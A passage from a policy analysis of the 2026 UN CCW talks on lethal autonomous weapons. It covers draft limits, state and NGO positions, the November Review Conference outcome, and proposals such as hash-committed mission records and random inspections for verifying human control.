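Several limits in earlier drafts did not reach the final text. The December draft restricted these weapons to military objects, but the July version did not. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) called for a restriction to objectives that are military by nature. It gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. Planners may correctly list the bus as a target, but it may be back in civilian use when the weapon finds it. A tank rarely changes in this way, so the restriction would protect civilians when nobody is there to notice that an object's use has changed.

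The ICRC also wanted to ban weapons triggered by the presence of people, which no version of the draft had done. Human Rights Watch agreed that the prohibitions should cover weapons that target people, but was willing to leave this for later negotiations.

The Chair's proposal of 1 September omitted the limit on the number of engagements. Denmark welcomed the deletion, while the ICRC, Norway and Nigeria wanted the limit restored. Norway said that the broader phrase "scale of operation" may cover it, but that a number gives a commander more guidance. China wanted to drop the limits on duration and area as well, keeping only the limit on types of target.

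On 3 September the Chair removed a paragraph on manufacturing, acquiring and transferring weapons that cannot comply with the law. According to the day's United Nations transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" might weaken duties that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. Another of his amendments may matter more for distributed control. The text would now call for ensuring only that people can understand a weapon, not that they do, because actual understanding is difficult to ensure. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition has the same weakness.

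Human Rights Watch and Türkiye both supported the report's text but disagreed about whether it should lead to a treaty. Human Rights Watch concluded in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress made in the talks but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Türkiye's delegate said that the text creates no new obligations, that its references to control and human judgment do not require constant direct control at every phase, and that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument.

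Russia welcomed the report a week later, at a meeting to prepare for the convention's Review Conference. Its delegate called human control an important element in complying with humanitarian law but said each state should decide on its "specific forms and methods", according to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. If every state may choose the form, a rule requiring control excludes very little. Ukraine had earlier said that leaving control undefined can be a deliberate strategy, but that states should adopt it knowing that some will use the gap against the spirit of the law.

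### The Review Conference of November 2026

At the conference, seven states (Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama) led the push for a binding protocol. Midway through, Stop Killer Robots announced in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* that 98 states supported one. But Jurist describes the same 98 as supporting a binding instrument or being open to negotiating one.

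The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing law already governs these weapons. Because the 128 parties decide by consensus, these two positions were enough to block a mandate to negotiate a treaty. On 21 November the parties agreed that the Group would spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an international instrument. They will decide whether the instrument becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework only when the drafting ends.

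Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called this a significant step forward. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules and repeated its call for "meaningful human control", a phrase that had been dropped from the drafts. Austria had warned in September that another round of discussion would not resolve the issues left open by the last one.

Leaving the text's legal form undecided will probably affect its content. Governments may accept stricter measures in a text they expect to be voluntary, and then resist making it binding. Or delegates may weaken each clause in case it later becomes law. This happened to some extent in September, when Türkiye insisted that every "must" reflected only duties a state already had.

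### How outsiders could check

No clause in the December draft would let one state inspect another. States would exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy, and would investigate their own incidents through internal mechanisms. Türkiye put on record that the final report should not oblige anyone to share source code or training data. China, discussing the chain of command, said that how countries handle responsibility is an internal affair.

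Such secrecy would make checks harder under either model, but the single-operator model at least produces a record for every attack. Distributed control may produce one set of records for a mission with thirty strikes, and most of those records will contain secrets about targets and tactics.

Legislatures are the most realistic outside check on the earlier layers of control. The US Congress has required the Pentagon to report regularly on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Members with security clearance could ask how often the senior panels refused a weapon or the deputy secretary waived their review. Other governments and the public would normally see none of this information.

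States could show each other how their procedures work, without revealing a real operation, by publishing their answers to realistic scenarios. UNIDIR ran four workshops during the September session in which delegates applied humanitarian law to such scenarios, according to UNODA's programme. A scenario might involve a weapon that confuses tractors with launchers and would search a farming valley for two hours. A government could state whether its rules would require a live operator, a smaller search area or a decision not to use the weapon. The answers would be evidence of policy, though not of conduct in war, and would expose states that use the words "control and human judgment" to mean almost nothing.

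For real missions, an armed force could commit itself to limits in advance without disclosing them. Before launch, it would record the approved area, hours, target profile, software version and responsible officer's name in a file, along with a long random number. A standard program would convert the file into a short string of characters, called a hash, which changes if even one letter of the file changes. The force would deposit the hash with a neutral body. Nobody can reconstruct the file from the hash, so the mission stays secret. After a disputed strike, the force would give the file to an investigator, who could check it against the hash to confirm that nobody had since altered it, for example by enlarging the approved area to include a farm that the weapon had hit.

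A dishonest state could deposit several files for each mission and later produce whichever suited it. To prevent this, the neutral body would have to accept only one numbered deposit per mission. A state could also launch missions without depositing anything, but a strike with no matching deposit would itself raise suspicion.

Numbered deposits would also let inspectors choose missions at random rather than examine only the disasters. If 5 per cent of a force's missions went ahead without a proper check of the weapon's known weaknesses, a random sample of 59 missions would have about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors would need to see classified files to recognise such a mission, and few governments would agree to that now. Inspectors would also need to interview the officer who signed, because the file could not show whether the officer had understood the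 warning about tractors.
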